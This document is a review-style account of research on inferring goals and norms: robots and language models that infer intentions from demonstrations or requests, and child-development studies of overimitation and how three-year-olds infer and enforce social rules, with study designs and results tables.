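In the mazes and the benchmark, researchers wrote down the possible goals in advance, but a robot in a kitchen faces too many to list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) to suggest goals, and a planner to evaluate them.

Their system first turns camera footage of a demonstration into a three-dimensional model of the objects. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then writes several possible explanations as short computer programs. One might be "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". For each program, the planner estimates how likely a sensible person with that aim would be to act as the demonstrator did. The vision-language model uses these scores to revise its suggestions. In a new room, the robot applies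 the best program to the objects there and plans its movements from scratch.

The planner also takes into account what the demonstrator could have done instead. A detour counts as evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct route was available, as with the gap in the maze. The system also favors explanations that fit the details. For example, someone might move a mug to a coaster and keep it upright throughout. Many easier movements would have got the mug there but tipped it on the way, so the careful movement is evidence that keeping it upright was part of the task.

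This second feature is promising for norms about how to do things. The planner's language can express constraints that hold throughout a task, and a rule against crossing in front of the television could in principle be one. But the system would learn the rule only as part of this person's task. The calculation doesn't represent whether other people must follow it or whether anyone would object if they didn't.

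The researchers tested the system on a real robot arm with four long tidying and sorting tasks. After one demonstration, it identified the intended task in three of the four. Its plans for new scenes were correct 42 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scoring, the figure after three demonstrations fell to 10 per cent.

This is good evidence that the scoring helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Zandonati and colleagues also report an advantage of only 28 percentage points over baselines with three demonstrations. That smaller figure may come from a comparison with a version without the scoring that did better when its prompt left out the reconstructed scene. The success rates cover only the plans, and the arm sometimes missed or dropped things when carrying them out. The demonstrators controlled the arm through a virtual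 reality headset, so the system never had to interpret a human body.

The team also ran a larger set of 35 simpler puzzles about sliding shapes around a table on a screen. With three demonstrations, the full system succeeded on 59 per cent of the spatial puzzles, compared with 22 per cent for the version without a planner. The full system's success fell to 24 per cent on puzzles that added an "if" or some counting. People who watched the demonstrations and described the rule were also far from perfect.

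### Robots that imitate without working out a goal

Most robots that learn from demonstrations use end-to-end learning, in which a network turns camera images into movements without a separate step for inferring goals. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models by showing them a video of a person doing a task and then giving them a scene that differed from the video to varying degrees.

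The table illustrates the four levels with making tea. The success rates are averages for four of the models on real robots, as judged by people who did not know which model they were watching. All four had trained first on a large collection of paired human and robot recordings, then on ten robot demonstrations of each test task.

| Level | The robot's scene | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
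| L0 | Same objects, same layout | The same tea bag in the same place | 42% |
| L1 | Same objects, new layout | The tea bag is somewhere else | 42% |
| L2 | Different object of the same kind | Loose leaves instead of a bag | 39% |
| L3 | Different kind of object, same purpose | Matcha powder to mix in | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these models perform adequately until the same purpose requires a different kind of object. The average scores support this, but much of the drop comes from one model. XSkill, the best of the four at the easier levels, fell from 56 per cent at L2 to 29 per cent at L3. The other three averaged about 33 per cent at L2 and 29 per cent at L3, and one of them did not fall.

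It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from understanding the purpose. One of the four models, π0.5, works from written instructions, so the researchers gave it a detailed description of the video that included the intent. Its success rate still fell from 37 to 28 per cent. A robot may correctly infer that the person wants a hot drink and still handle the spoon and powder badly. Similarly, an infant who fails to copy an action may have understood its purpose but lacked the skill to carry it out.

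The robots did much worse on tasks for which they had no robot demonstrations. In simulation, no model succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time, although the best managed 81 per cent on familiar tasks. Real robots did somewhat better, with XSkill reaching 29 per cent. When XSkill was given ten demonstrations in addition to its earlier training, its success rate in simulation rose to 73 per cent, compared with 35 per cent from the ten demonstrations alone.

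In this test, a robot succeeds at L3 by keeping the purpose and changing the method. A newcomer to a group often has to do the reverse, so even a robot with a perfect L3 score would have shown only half of the ability a newcomer needs.

### Intentions behind words

Language models mainly have to infer intentions from requests. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) propose in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that a model understands what users want if its answers stay the same when only the wording changes, and differ when the purpose changes. For example, it should give the same answer to a traveller who asks for the quickest way to Terminal B and to one who complains that the terminal is very far and asks about shortcuts.

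To get natural variations in wording, the researchers passed each request through a series of languages and back into English. They then split the variation in a model's answers into three shares:

$$\text{intent} + \text{wording} + \text{remaining randomness} = 1$$

If a model understands its users, their intent should account for a large share of the variation in its responses, and their wording for a small share. Kunievsky and Evans tested five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families on requests about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. Intent generally accounted for a larger share in larger models, but the gains were often modest and varied between topics. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

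The researchers acknowledge that the test measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that misread every request for directions as a request for opening hours could still do well, as long as it gave different hours for different places. Someone must also decide in advance which requests share a purpose. That is a reasonable requirement for questions about airports, but it is harder to meet for a remark like "It's getting late", which in some households means that guests should leave.

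### The same answers by another route

Tests using pictures of people doing things are closer to the infant studies. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed 37 vision-language models 100 images of ambiguous social situations and asked about the people's intentions. Every model beat chance, which was about 25 per cent, and the best, including GPT-4o, came close to human accuracy. The same models were also asked how a group of cans would look to a doll viewing the cans from another angle. None beat chance, and many seemed to describe the cans as they appeared in the image.

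Gao and colleagues suggest that the models recognise intentions from context, without simulating anyone's mind. A person holding a watering can near a plant usually wants to water it, and a model trained on thousands of similar pictures can recognise that intention without working out the reason for it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because everyday scenes are much more common in training data than scenes with cans and dolls. A model that fails at imagining another viewpoint can also still reason about goals, since the maze calculation does so without representing viewpoints.

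A more revealing test changes the situation so that familiar associations give the wrong answer. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this with mazes in which players collect coloured keys to reach gems behind locked doors. Normally a key opens a door of its own colour. Under one variant's instructions, a key opens only a door of a different colour, so the same moves in the same maze can suggest a different gem.

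Their system, LIRAS, uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to turn the instructions and pictures into a formal description of the maze, and then runs an inverse planner on it. Its ratings matched people's better than those of OpenAI's o3, a much larger model that reasoned without a planner. When the researchers kept the formal description but had the language model infer the goals itself, the match with human ratings was significantly worse, so in this case the planner contributed something the language model could not. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the gap may have narrowed.

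Systems with an explicit planner perform, by design, the calculation that children are thought to perform. It is less certain that children actually do this, because a rule that considers only the last move predicted adults' judgements almost as well. End-to-end systems may have learned an equivalent calculation, or many associations that usually give the same answer. The difference may hardly matter for a robot in an ordinary common room, but it would become apparent in a home whose customs are contrary to what one would expect from the room, such as one where residents leave the best armchair empty.

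## Copying actions that serve no purpose

An observer who infers goals by asking what would make an action sensible will have trouble with actions that achieve nothing. Children see adults perform such actions every day and often copy them, which is called overimitation. In a typical case, a preschooler watches someone tap a box with a stick and then open its door. The child will usually tap the box too, although the door opens just as well without the tap. Such copying could help children learn arbitrary norms, but they might also copy the tapping for reasons unrelated to norms.

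### What counts as overimitation

*'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 studies, defines overimitation as copying actions that the observer can see are causally unnecessary for the goal of the sequence. The unnecessary action has to be an extra step. Copying an adult who turns on a lamp with their forehead doesn't count, because the forehead touch, though odd, does turn on the lamp. If the adult had clapped twice and then pressed the lamp by hand, copying the claps would be overimitation.

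The child must also be able to see that the step is useless. If the box is opaque, tapping it might release a hidden catch, and a child who copies the tap is learning how the object works. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. As Hoehl and colleagues point out, a child who has grown up with remote controls might reasonably suspect that a bolt on the outside of a clear box affects something inside it. Children who copy extra steps also tend to copy inefficient methods, which suggests that the two behaviours have related causes.

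### Chimpanzees, children and a clear box

The first systematic test, Horner and Whiten's (2005) *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared children with chimpanzees using two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each box had a bolt covering a hole in the top and a door covering a hole in the front. The reward lay in a tube behind the front hole. A demonstrator removed the bolt and pushed a rod into the top hole, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened the door and used the rod to pull out the reward. With the clear box, anyone could see that the rod in the top hole never got near the tube.

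The participants were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four. Each saw three demonstrations before their first turn. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table shows the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
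| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see what it did and mostly dropped it when they could. Those that began with the clear box seem to have applied what they learned to the opaque one. In two further tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach the food rather than one that couldn't, so they had some idea that a tool must touch the reward and that a clear barrier would block it. The children copied the useless step with either box.

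Three- and four-year-olds know enough about causes to see that the step is useless, so ignorance is not an obvious explanation for copying it. Politeness is not an obvious one either. Children in a pilot study said they thought the game was about copying the experimenter, so in the main study she told children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and left the room. They still copied her, and most then put the bolt and door back before calling her, so she could not have told from the box what they had done.

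The comparison between species is less certain than the result for children, because the demonstrator was human in both cases, the chimpanzees worked for food and the children for a sticker, and the groups were small. According to Hoehl and colleagues, a few later studies of apes gave consistent results.

### Three explanations

*Why do children overimitate?* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2013) sets out the main explanations using the following notation. An adult performs a useless action A and a useful action B, and B produces an effect E. The child then does both.

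Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil, who named overimitation in 2007, proposed that children copy a useless step because they mistakenly think it helps cause the result. In their view, children automatically treat whatever an adult does on purpose as necessary. This would be a good rule of thumb in a world full of devices whose workings are hidden, and it would fail mainly in experiments where a useless step is added deliberately.

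Over and Carpenter argue in *The Social Side of Imitation* that children often copy to be like the other person and to belong to the group. On this account, a child may know that an action is useless and still copy it to show the adult that they are alike.

Ben Kenward and colleagues suggested in 2011 that children take the useless step, A, as something one ought to do. Keupp and colleagues, who developed the idea, compare A to the rule in football that players must not use their hands to move the ball. Carrying the ball over the line would be easier, but the players would no longer be playing football. In their view, the child sees A, B and E as one activity, and leaving out A means doing it wrongly.

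All three explanations predict that the child will copy A, so copying alone is not evidence for one over the others. Their predictions differ when the circumstances change.

| What happens | Mistaken about the cause | Wants to be like the adult | Sees the step as part of the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone succeeds without the step | Copying stops | Copying continues | Copying continues |
| The adult leaves the room | No change | Copying falls | No change |
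| The adult asks only for the result | No change | Depends on what the child thinks will please | Copying falls |
| A puppet succeeds without the step | No objection | No objection | The child objects |

### Evidence for and against a mistaken belief

Lyons and colleagues tried hard to stop children from overimitating. They gave the children examples of "silly" actions until they could reliably tell useless steps from useful ones, told them not to do anything silly, and left them alone with the box. The children still copied the useless steps. In a later experiment, children raced an orangutan puppet to the reward and repeatedly lost because they kept performing the extra steps. Their willingness to lose suggests they thought the steps were needed to get the reward. But Hoehl and colleagues propose that the children may have thought the steps were a rule of the game, which the puppet ought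 to follow as well.

The best evidence that children copy useless actions because of a mistaken belief about causes comes from an experiment with two containers. Five-year-olds watched an adult perform a useless action on one container and then take a reward from the other. When a bridge connected the containers, the children copied the useless action. When the bridge had a gap in it, they did so no more often than children would without a demonstration. If the children were following a custom, the gap should not have mattered. It might matter if they believed the action helped the adult get the reward, since even infants seem to expect that one object must touch another to move it.

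Other findings are hard to reconcile with a mistaken belief. Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds what they were about to do and why. The children could explain the useful step. Many also planned to do the useless one but said they didn't know why, although they may have held a belief they couldn't put into words. A 2014 study by Lauren Marsh and colleagues, using simple, familiar objects, found that children aged five to eight who had copied a useless action were more likely to call it "silly" afterwards. Mark Nielsen and colleagues had an adult perform the useless action after reaching the goal, when it could no longer help, and children still copied it at high rates.

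If children copy a useless action because they mistakenly believe it is necessary, seeing someone else succeed without it should correct them. Keupp and colleagues tested 95 children aged three and five, who took a turn, watched a puppet produce the effect without the useless action, and then took another turn. All but one child still performed the useless action in at least one of three games. The rate fell somewhat from the first turn to the second, so the puppet's success may have corrected some children.

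Learning an efficient way to operate a box first can also protect children against overimitation, but it doesn't always. In an experiment by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, five-year-olds who first saw the efficient method stopped performing useless actions altogether. When a second adult later demonstrated the longer version, a few children took up some of its steps, but the group performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. But Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli found in 2010 that children who had discovered an efficient method for themselves switched to a longer one after an adult showed it to them.

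Children probably copy some unnecessary steps because they mistakenly believe the steps are needed, especially with new objects and when nobody is watching. That does not explain why they keep copying steps that they have just seen to be unnecessary.

### Copying in order to belong

Nielsen and Cornelia Blank had two adults open a box in front of a child, one with useless steps and the other without. One adult then left, and the other handed the child the box. Children copied the useless steps if the adult who had performed them stayed, and left them out if that adult had gone. The children had seen both demonstrations either way, so they could not have had different beliefs about the box.

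Over and Carpenter cite further evidence that children copy partly to communicate with others. Five-year-olds make sure the adult can see them copying. Children also copy more faithfully after watching a video in which a group of shapes excludes another shape, perhaps because the video reminds them of being left out. Pressure to fit in similarly affects what children say. In one study, four-year-olds went along with a majority's obviously wrong answer in about 40 per cent of trials when they answered in public, but hardly ever when they answered in private.

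However, the Scottish children copied even when they were alone in the room, which they should not have done if copying were only a message to others. Over and Carpenter say that children can feel social pressure without anyone applying it. This is plausible, since adults do too, but it makes the account harder to test, because copying in private no longer counts against it. Studies of autistic children might have helped, since many researchers think that autistic children have less desire to be like others, but some found less overimitation and others found no difference.

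In 2014 Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues tested five-year-olds who were alone with the box and free to get the reward however they liked. The children copied useless steps about as often from a stranger who ignored them as from a friendly adult who had played with them and spoken to them directly. This is hard to explain if children copy because they want to be liked. The first adult's manner made a difference only later, when a second adult showed them the short method. The children switched to the short method if the second adult addressed them, but if she ignored them, those who had learned the long method from the friendly adult kept using it.

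The children may have been checking which method they should use. A stranger who skips a step could be ignorant or careless, but an adult who looks at the child while skipping the step is showing that skipping is acceptable. This interpretation fits the third explanation at least as well as the second, but the experiment did not test it directly.

### "Daxing" and "ringing the bells"

To separate the third explanation from the others, Keupp and colleagues needed to change how children understood an activity while keeping the movements the same. In one of their games, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. The clock hand had no connection with the marble.

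For half of the children, the adult first showed how to ring the bell, then said she would do something else, called "daxing", and performed the whole sequence. This drew attention to the method. For the others, she said she was going to ring the bells and performed the same sequence, which drew attention to the goal. After each child had a turn, a puppet played twice, leaving out the clock hand once. After each of the puppet's turns, the experimenter asked whether the puppet had done it correctly.

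Children copied the useless action at similarly high rates in both groups, but the groups differed in what they expected of the puppet. Children objected in 29 per cent of the games in which it left out the useless step, and hardly ever when it included the step. About half of the children objected at least once, mostly in the language of rules, such as "you must do it like this". Objections were more common in the group that had heard about daxing. This was true even when the researchers counted only objections made after the bell had rung, when no child could have thought that the puppet had failed to ring it.

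The answers to the experimenter's question were less consistent. In both groups, five-year-olds called the omission wrong and the full sequence correct more often than chance, but three-year-olds did not. They may have found the question too difficult, as three-year-olds often do. Repeatedly asking about correctness might also have encouraged children to look for mistakes, but that would apply equally to both groups.

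A second study, *Over-imitation is not automatic* (Keupp, Behne and colleagues, 2015), kept the demonstration the same for everyone and changed only the request that followed. Thirty-two preschoolers watched an adult complete practical tasks, such as finding the missing pieces of a puzzle. The adult performed a useless action, then opened a strip of Velcro and turned over a transparent cup to get a piece, and called the whole sequence "daxing". She then asked the child either to dax or to find a piece. Each child received both kinds of request, with different tasks.

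Children performed the useless action 74 per cent of the time when asked to dax and 29 per cent of the time when asked to find a piece. More than half never performed it when looking for a piece. In six of the 17 cases where a child added it during that task, the child explained that this was daxing. The children had therefore remembered both the short and the long version, and chose between them according to the task.

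Another 30 children watched a puppet that always left out the useless step. Seven of the 15 who had heard the puppet say it would dax objected at least once, compared with two of the 15 who had heard it say it would not dax but collect a piece. The groups are so small that moving two or three children from one to the other would remove the effect, but its direction is the same as in the larger study.

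Automatic beliefs about causes do not explain these results, because the children saw the same actions with the same effects. The wish to be like the adult explains part of them. A child who wants to please may do the long version when the adult asks for daxing and the short one when she asks for a puzzle piece. It is less clear why such a child would correct a puppet. Over and Carpenter's account allows for this, since they think children learn norms when they want both to acquire a skill and to belong. But a child who has learned the norm believes that other people should do the step too, which is the third explanation.

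Children who copied the useless action more often were no more likely to object when the puppet left it out, and none of the explanations neatly accounts for this. If the same belief about a rule caused both behaviours, children who copied more should also have objected more. The study had little chance of finding such a link, because it had only 15 children in each group and they copied the action in 85 per cent of trials. Still, copying and objecting may have partly separate causes.

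### When copying has a price

Hoehl and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Keupp and others changed the useless action so that performing it made the experimenter lose a valuable item. Children copied the action less often than when it was harmless, whether the adult had presented the sequence as a convention or as a way to get a result. This suggests that they were not copying automatically, since they would then have kept copying despite the harm. Their objections to the puppet also changed.

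The reviewers take this as evidence against the wish to affiliate, but that seems too strong, because a child who wants to make friends also has reason not to destroy someone's belongings. The result does show that children weigh copying a useless step against other considerations. They can care about a convention and still put the norm against harming people first.

The finding that children copy less when copying has drawbacks holds most clearly when the drawbacks fall on someone else. The children who raced the orangutan kept copying even though they kept losing. Zhao (2023) gave children a task with marshmallows as rewards, and some copied the actions needed to build a tower even though this got them fewer marshmallows. Others first stacked the materials as the adult had done and then found their own way to get more. This is roughly what one would expect if children regard the step as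 an obligation, since people keep to obligations even when they lose out somewhat by doing so. However, a child who only wanted to finish the tower would behave in the same way.

Hoehl and colleagues combine the explanations into a model with two factors, how much the child is trying to learn an efficient method and how much pressure the child feels to comply. When pressure is high, because the adult is watching or uses the language of rules, children copy almost everything, including steps that could not affect the reward. When pressure is low and the child is focused on the result, they drop those steps. This explains why the gap in the bridge kept children from copying when they were alone and had been warned against silliness, while the disconnected clock hand did not when the experimenter was sitting beside them. The model fits the existing studies partly because the reviewers designed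 it to, so a better test is their prediction that children will copy less from someone they dislike or see as an outsider.

### Toddlers, adults and other cultures

Overimitation is rare in the second year of life. *I wanna be like you* (Dragon and Poulin-Dubois, 2025) adapted the preschool task for infants aged 16 to 21 months. An experimenter opened three boxes, each with two useful actions and one useless one. On average, infants copied 16 per cent of the useless actions and 89 per cent of the useful ones. About 41 per cent of infants copied at least one useless action. That figure rose to 71 per cent when the researchers also counted late or approximate copies, such as shaking a box instead of lifting it.

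Dragon and Poulin-Dubois also tested whether overimitation is linked to the wish to belong. They offered infants toys from a woman and a robot on a screen, and expected those who preferred the woman's toy to overimitate more. They found no such link, but the infants reached for the robot's toy as often as the woman's, so the task probably did not measure attachment to one's own group at this age.

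Other studies have found similarly low rates at 23 and 30 months. Copying then rises steeply until age three or four and more slowly afterwards, and adults tested on the same clear box copy nearly every useless step. Part of the early rise may reflect memory rather than motivation. Speidel (2021) notes that adding a useless step makes the sequence longer and harder to process, and that memory and processing improve with age. A toddler who skips the tap may have judged it useless or forgotten it. The infants' good performance on the useful actions doesn't rule out forgetting, because seeing the box still shut reminds them to try something else.

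With familiar activities, the trend can reverse. When researchers added a useless action to a routine such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied it less than three-year-olds did. Five-year-olds already know how to make a sandwich, which makes them less likely to adopt a new step.

Most of this research comes from rich Western countries. Nielsen and Tomaselli found in 2010 that children in Bushman communities in southern Africa also overimitate, and do so more as they get older. Later studies found overimitation in Japan and Vanuatu. But Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported in 2015 that children aged four to seven from the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people in the Central African Republic, hardly overimitated, while children from another local group, the Ngandu, did. Aka adults, however, copied useless steps as often as Western adults do.

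Hewlett and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how egalitarian a society is and how its adults raise children. A comparison between Vanuatu and the United States offers some support. Parents in Vanuatu were more likely than American parents to see conforming as intelligent and good behaviour. Their children copied more than American children when the adult presented the task as a way to get a result, but both groups copied at high rates when the adult presented it as a convention. A single study of the Aka cannot establish the cause, and a puzzle box handed over by a researcher may mean something different to children who rarely meet either. But Aka children grow up to share their community's customs, and if they learn these without copying useless steps at four or five, overimitation at that age is not necessary for learning norms.

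Being in a laboratory probably makes children overimitate more. They know that an adult has arranged something special for them, that nothing bad will happen, and that there is no hurry. They may copy a strange step to prove that they were paying attention. When researchers told children that the experiment was over and let them open the box themselves, children in one study kept overimitating, while most in another switched to the efficient method. But the laboratory does not fully explain overimitation. Andrew Whiten and colleagues had a stranger operate a puzzle box in public. The children and adults who came after did not know they were in a study, and both groups copied the useless actions.

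### Why copying alone is weak evidence

When a child copies a useless step, this is weak evidence for any one of the three explanations, because all three predict it. The head touch of an adult wrapped in a blanket is weak evidence for a similar reason. A machine that replayed a recording of the demonstration would copy every step without having learned any norm.

Children who skip useless steps with a puzzle box can still learn a conventional game about as well as children who copy those steps. In *Spreading the game*, Stengelin, Schleihauf and colleagues (2022) tested 149 five-year-olds and selected 32 who overimitated in both of two tasks and 32 who did so in neither. They taught both groups new games with no practical purpose and asked them to explain the games to another child on video. The two groups adopted and passed on about the same number of rules and materials. However, the overimitators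 more often said that one "must" or "ought to" play in a certain way, and the others altered the games more often at first. Children who don't overimitate therefore seem to treat the rules as less binding.

In the 2015 study, on each child's first task of each kind, 15 of the 32 children performed the useless step only when the adult asked them to dax. Three did it only when she asked for the result, five did it under both requests, and nine did it under neither. A child who copied everything, or who thought the step was necessary for getting the puzzle piece, would have done it under both requests. The 15 who did it only when asked to dax had apparently learned that the step was a convention of that activity and not of the other. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* (2025) likewise calls children "highly selective imitators" despite their strong tendency to copy.

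Selectivity can have other causes. In the experiment with the two adults, children adjusted to whoever was in the room. Selective copying is evidence of a norm only if it depends on the activity and not just on who is present. Suppose a new care worker has started to carry trays behind the television, as her colleagues do. If she does this only when the manager is watching, she has learned something about the manager. She has probably learned the custom if she does it whenever residents are watching a programme and takes the short way when the room is empty.

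## From a single action to a rule for everyone

Preschoolers often correct other people, even when the mistake doesn't affect them. In 2008 three psychologists based an experimental method on this habit, and it has produced much of what researchers know about how three-year-olds form rules. Later studies found that children will object in the language of rules after seeing one adult do something once, even though nobody has told them there is a rule. Researchers still disagree about how much these objections prove.

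### A puppet that plays it wrong

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German day-care centres. In one game, an experimenter used a small wooden bat to push a block across a Styrofoam board into a gutter, and called this "daxing". She also lifted one end of the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. After the child had a turn, a hand puppet called Max came in, said he was going to dax, and lifted the board.

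In the control condition, the experimenter presented the same two actions as equally good things to do with the objects and did not name either one. Max said only that he would show the child something, then lifted the board as before. Children who objected only because they disliked that way of moving the block should have objected equally often in both conditions.

The researchers distinguished normative protest, such as "It does not go like this!", from imperative protest, such as "Take the stick!", which may express only a wish. Three-year-olds made normative protests more often when Max had broken the rules of a game than when he had not. Two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers counted both kinds of protest together.

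The children in the control condition had never learned a rule, so in a second experiment every child learned the game. A half-red, half-blue block served as a die, and players could put a block through a hole in a wall only when the die showed blue. Max said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. Three-year-olds objected much more often when he had said he would dax. Two-year-olds did the same with a simpler game, though they hardly ever phrased their objections as rules.

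Games suit this purpose because their rules create the activity. The philosopher John Searle describes such rules with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, for example, a piece of wood counts as a queen only because players treat it as one, so a child cannot work out the rule by examining the wood.

The method also misses some children. Before the games, Max made practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed, so that children could get used to correcting him. Children who seldom corrected these mistakes also seldom protested during the games. Some of them probably noticed that he was breaking the rules but were too shy to say so.

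### A confident adult and an improvising one

In the 2008 study, an adult addressed the children directly, named the game and told them which action was wrong. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011), left out the names and the talk of right and wrong, and varied two other things. They tested 64 children close to their third birthday, in four groups of 16.

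For half of the children, the adult sat at their table, used their name and made eye contact three times during the action. These are ostensive cues, which signal to a child that the action is meant for them. The other children saw a stranger working at a separate table, talking to himself and never looking at anyone.

Within each half, the adult seemed either to recognise the objects or to improvise. When he seemed to recognise them, he took them from his own box and started straight away, raising a finger and humming as he worked. When he seemed to improvise, the box was not his, and he said "Huh, what's that?", put a finger to his chin and shrugged after each step. He performed the same action without difficulty in all four groups.

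The child then received the objects with the words "Now, you can have that". After the child's turn, Max, who had been asleep, came back and did something different with the objects for about 20 seconds while the experimenter looked away. Each child went through this with four sets of objects, including a catapult made from a cardboard tube and half a tennis ball. The table shows how many children in each group protested at least once.

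| | Adult seems to recognise the objects | Adult seems to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addresses the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Stranger works alone | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to recognise the objects and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether he had addressed the children made no detectable difference.

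Children also copied the recognising adult more faithfully, so they might have protested only because Max did something different from what they had just done themselves. To check, the researchers compared tasks in which children had copied equally well. Children who had copied the whole action protested 70 per cent of the time after the confident demonstration and 42 per cent of the time after the improvised one. Among those who had copied part of it, the rates were 48 and 16 per cent. The adult's manner therefore had an effect that differences in copying do not explain. In the 20 tasks in which children copied nothing, they protested only once, perhaps because they had not been paying attention.

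If children infer goals from actions, that can explain why an adult's manner matters to them. Someone who knows at once what to do with an odd object has probably done it before, so the action is probably not new. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that it could still be one person's habit, but suggest that children took the adult's familiarity as a sign of a convention.

The experiment also changed several things at once, including the owner of the box, the humming and the gestures. The raised finger may have conveyed some of the message that the researchers had removed from the words, if German three-year-olds already associate the gesture with instruction. In a later experiment by the same researchers, an adult raised her finger while saying "We do it like this!"

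### What teaching adds

The finding about ostensive cues matters because of natural pedagogy, a theory that Gergely Csibra developed with György Gergely, one of the researchers behind the lamp and blanket experiment. They propose that humans have a specialised ability to learn from teaching, and that eye contact or the child's name prompts the child to treat what follows as general knowledge about a kind of thing rather than a fact about one object on one occasion. This would help explain how children learn so much from so few demonstrations. If it also explained how they recognise norms, children whom the adult addressed should have protested more than children whom the adult did not address.

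Schmidt and colleagues anticipate the objection that the stranger was also teaching in a sense, because he sat close to the child, used objects that looked like toys, and reacted to them aloud. They answer that he gave none of the main cues the theory relies on, such as eye contact.

Defenders of the theory can also reply that Csibra and Gergely describe a bias towards general interpretations when someone addresses the child, so children may generalise at other times too. This explains why children protested after watching the stranger, but not why those whom the improvising adult addressed by name protested hardly more than those who saw a stranger improvise. A defender could say that an adult who looks puzzled while addressing a child is telling the child that he doesn't know what the objects are for. That seems reasonable, but it means that eye contact and a name are not enough by themselves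 to make a child see a rule.

Teaching may affect how long a child holds on to a rule. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) had 48 three-year-olds watch an adult either demonstrate an action for them or perform it alone at another table. Five puppets then took turns, all using the same alternative method, so each one added to the evidence that nobody else followed the supposed rule.

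When the first puppet did it differently, children in both groups protested about equally often. With the second puppet, children who had seen the demonstration made an average of 0.42 normative protests over two tasks, compared with 0.13 for the others. Other kinds of protest did not differ between the groups (0.58 and 0.54). From the third puppet on, the researchers found no reliable differences between the groups.

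If each group had 24 children, those averages amount to about ten normative protests compared with three. The effect is small and appeared with only one puppet in five, but the researchers had predicted it from earlier work on how children learn about objects. It fits the idea that children treat a demonstration as stronger evidence, so more counterexamples are needed to outweigh it. If so, a rule a child picks up by watching is more provisional than one someone has taught them.

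### One action, and no sign of a rule

In 2016 Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler and colleagues reported in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* that three-year-olds can infer a norm even without a hint such as an adult's confidence. The children saw an adult do something once, without any words or behaviour to indicate a norm. They still inferred one, even when the objects were junk, and enforced it when someone else did things differently.

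The researchers call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", meaning that they readily go from what someone does to what everyone ought to do. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* describes children as inferring norms where adults see none. Apart from the action itself, the children's main clue was that the adult had acted on purpose. Even one-year-olds can use this clue, since they are less likely to copy an action when an adult marks it as an accident by saying "Woops!"

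The 2011 experiment had given similar evidence. Children protested in roughly a quarter of the tasks even when the adult seemed to be making things up. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the warm-up was partly responsible. In it, Max tried to push wooden balls through holes with his nose and to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and if a child did nothing, an adult asked the child to help him. A child who has just seen this may watch Max closely and expect him to get things wrong. All four groups had the warm-up, so it cannot explain why children protested more after a confident demonstration, but it may have raised the rate of protest in every group.

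Most of what adults do follows no rule, so a child who saw a norm in every deliberate action would nearly always be wrong. Experiments are unusual, however, because when an adult handles a strange object in front of a three-year-old, there often is a right way to use it. Children may therefore infer rules more readily from the new objects in experiments than from a parent's choice of chair.

### Who has to follow the rule

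According to the 2016 study, children apply the norms they infer to "everyone equally". But *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012), mentioned earlier, suggests that this depends on the kind of norm. It compared offenders from the child's own group with outsiders, using two groups created within a few minutes. The child, the experimenter and Max were "Daxos" and had matching bracelets. A puppet called Henri had a black bracelet, spoke with a French accent and said he was a "Fendi" from very far away.

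Sixty-four children aged about three and a half took part. The experimenter said "We do it like this!" and showed the child an action. For some children, Max or Henri then played a game differently from the experimenter. For others, he destroyed something she had made, for example by bursting a balloon she had drawn a flower on. The table shows the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children protested. The last row comes from a follow-up with 32 other children.

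| What the puppet did | Puppet from the child's group | Puppet from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Played a game differently | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Destroyed something | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Played a game differently (follow-up) | 2.06 | 0.75 |

In the earlier study, children might have thought that "we" left Henri out, or that he, as a foreigner, had not understood the instruction. In the follow-up, the experimenter therefore said only "Look what I have here!" and the outsider spoke without an accent, but the difference remained.

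Whether the child liked the puppet also did not matter much. After Max had broken the rules of a game, 14 of 16 children still chose him over Henri to play with a toy dolphin, compared with only 7 of 16 after he had destroyed things.

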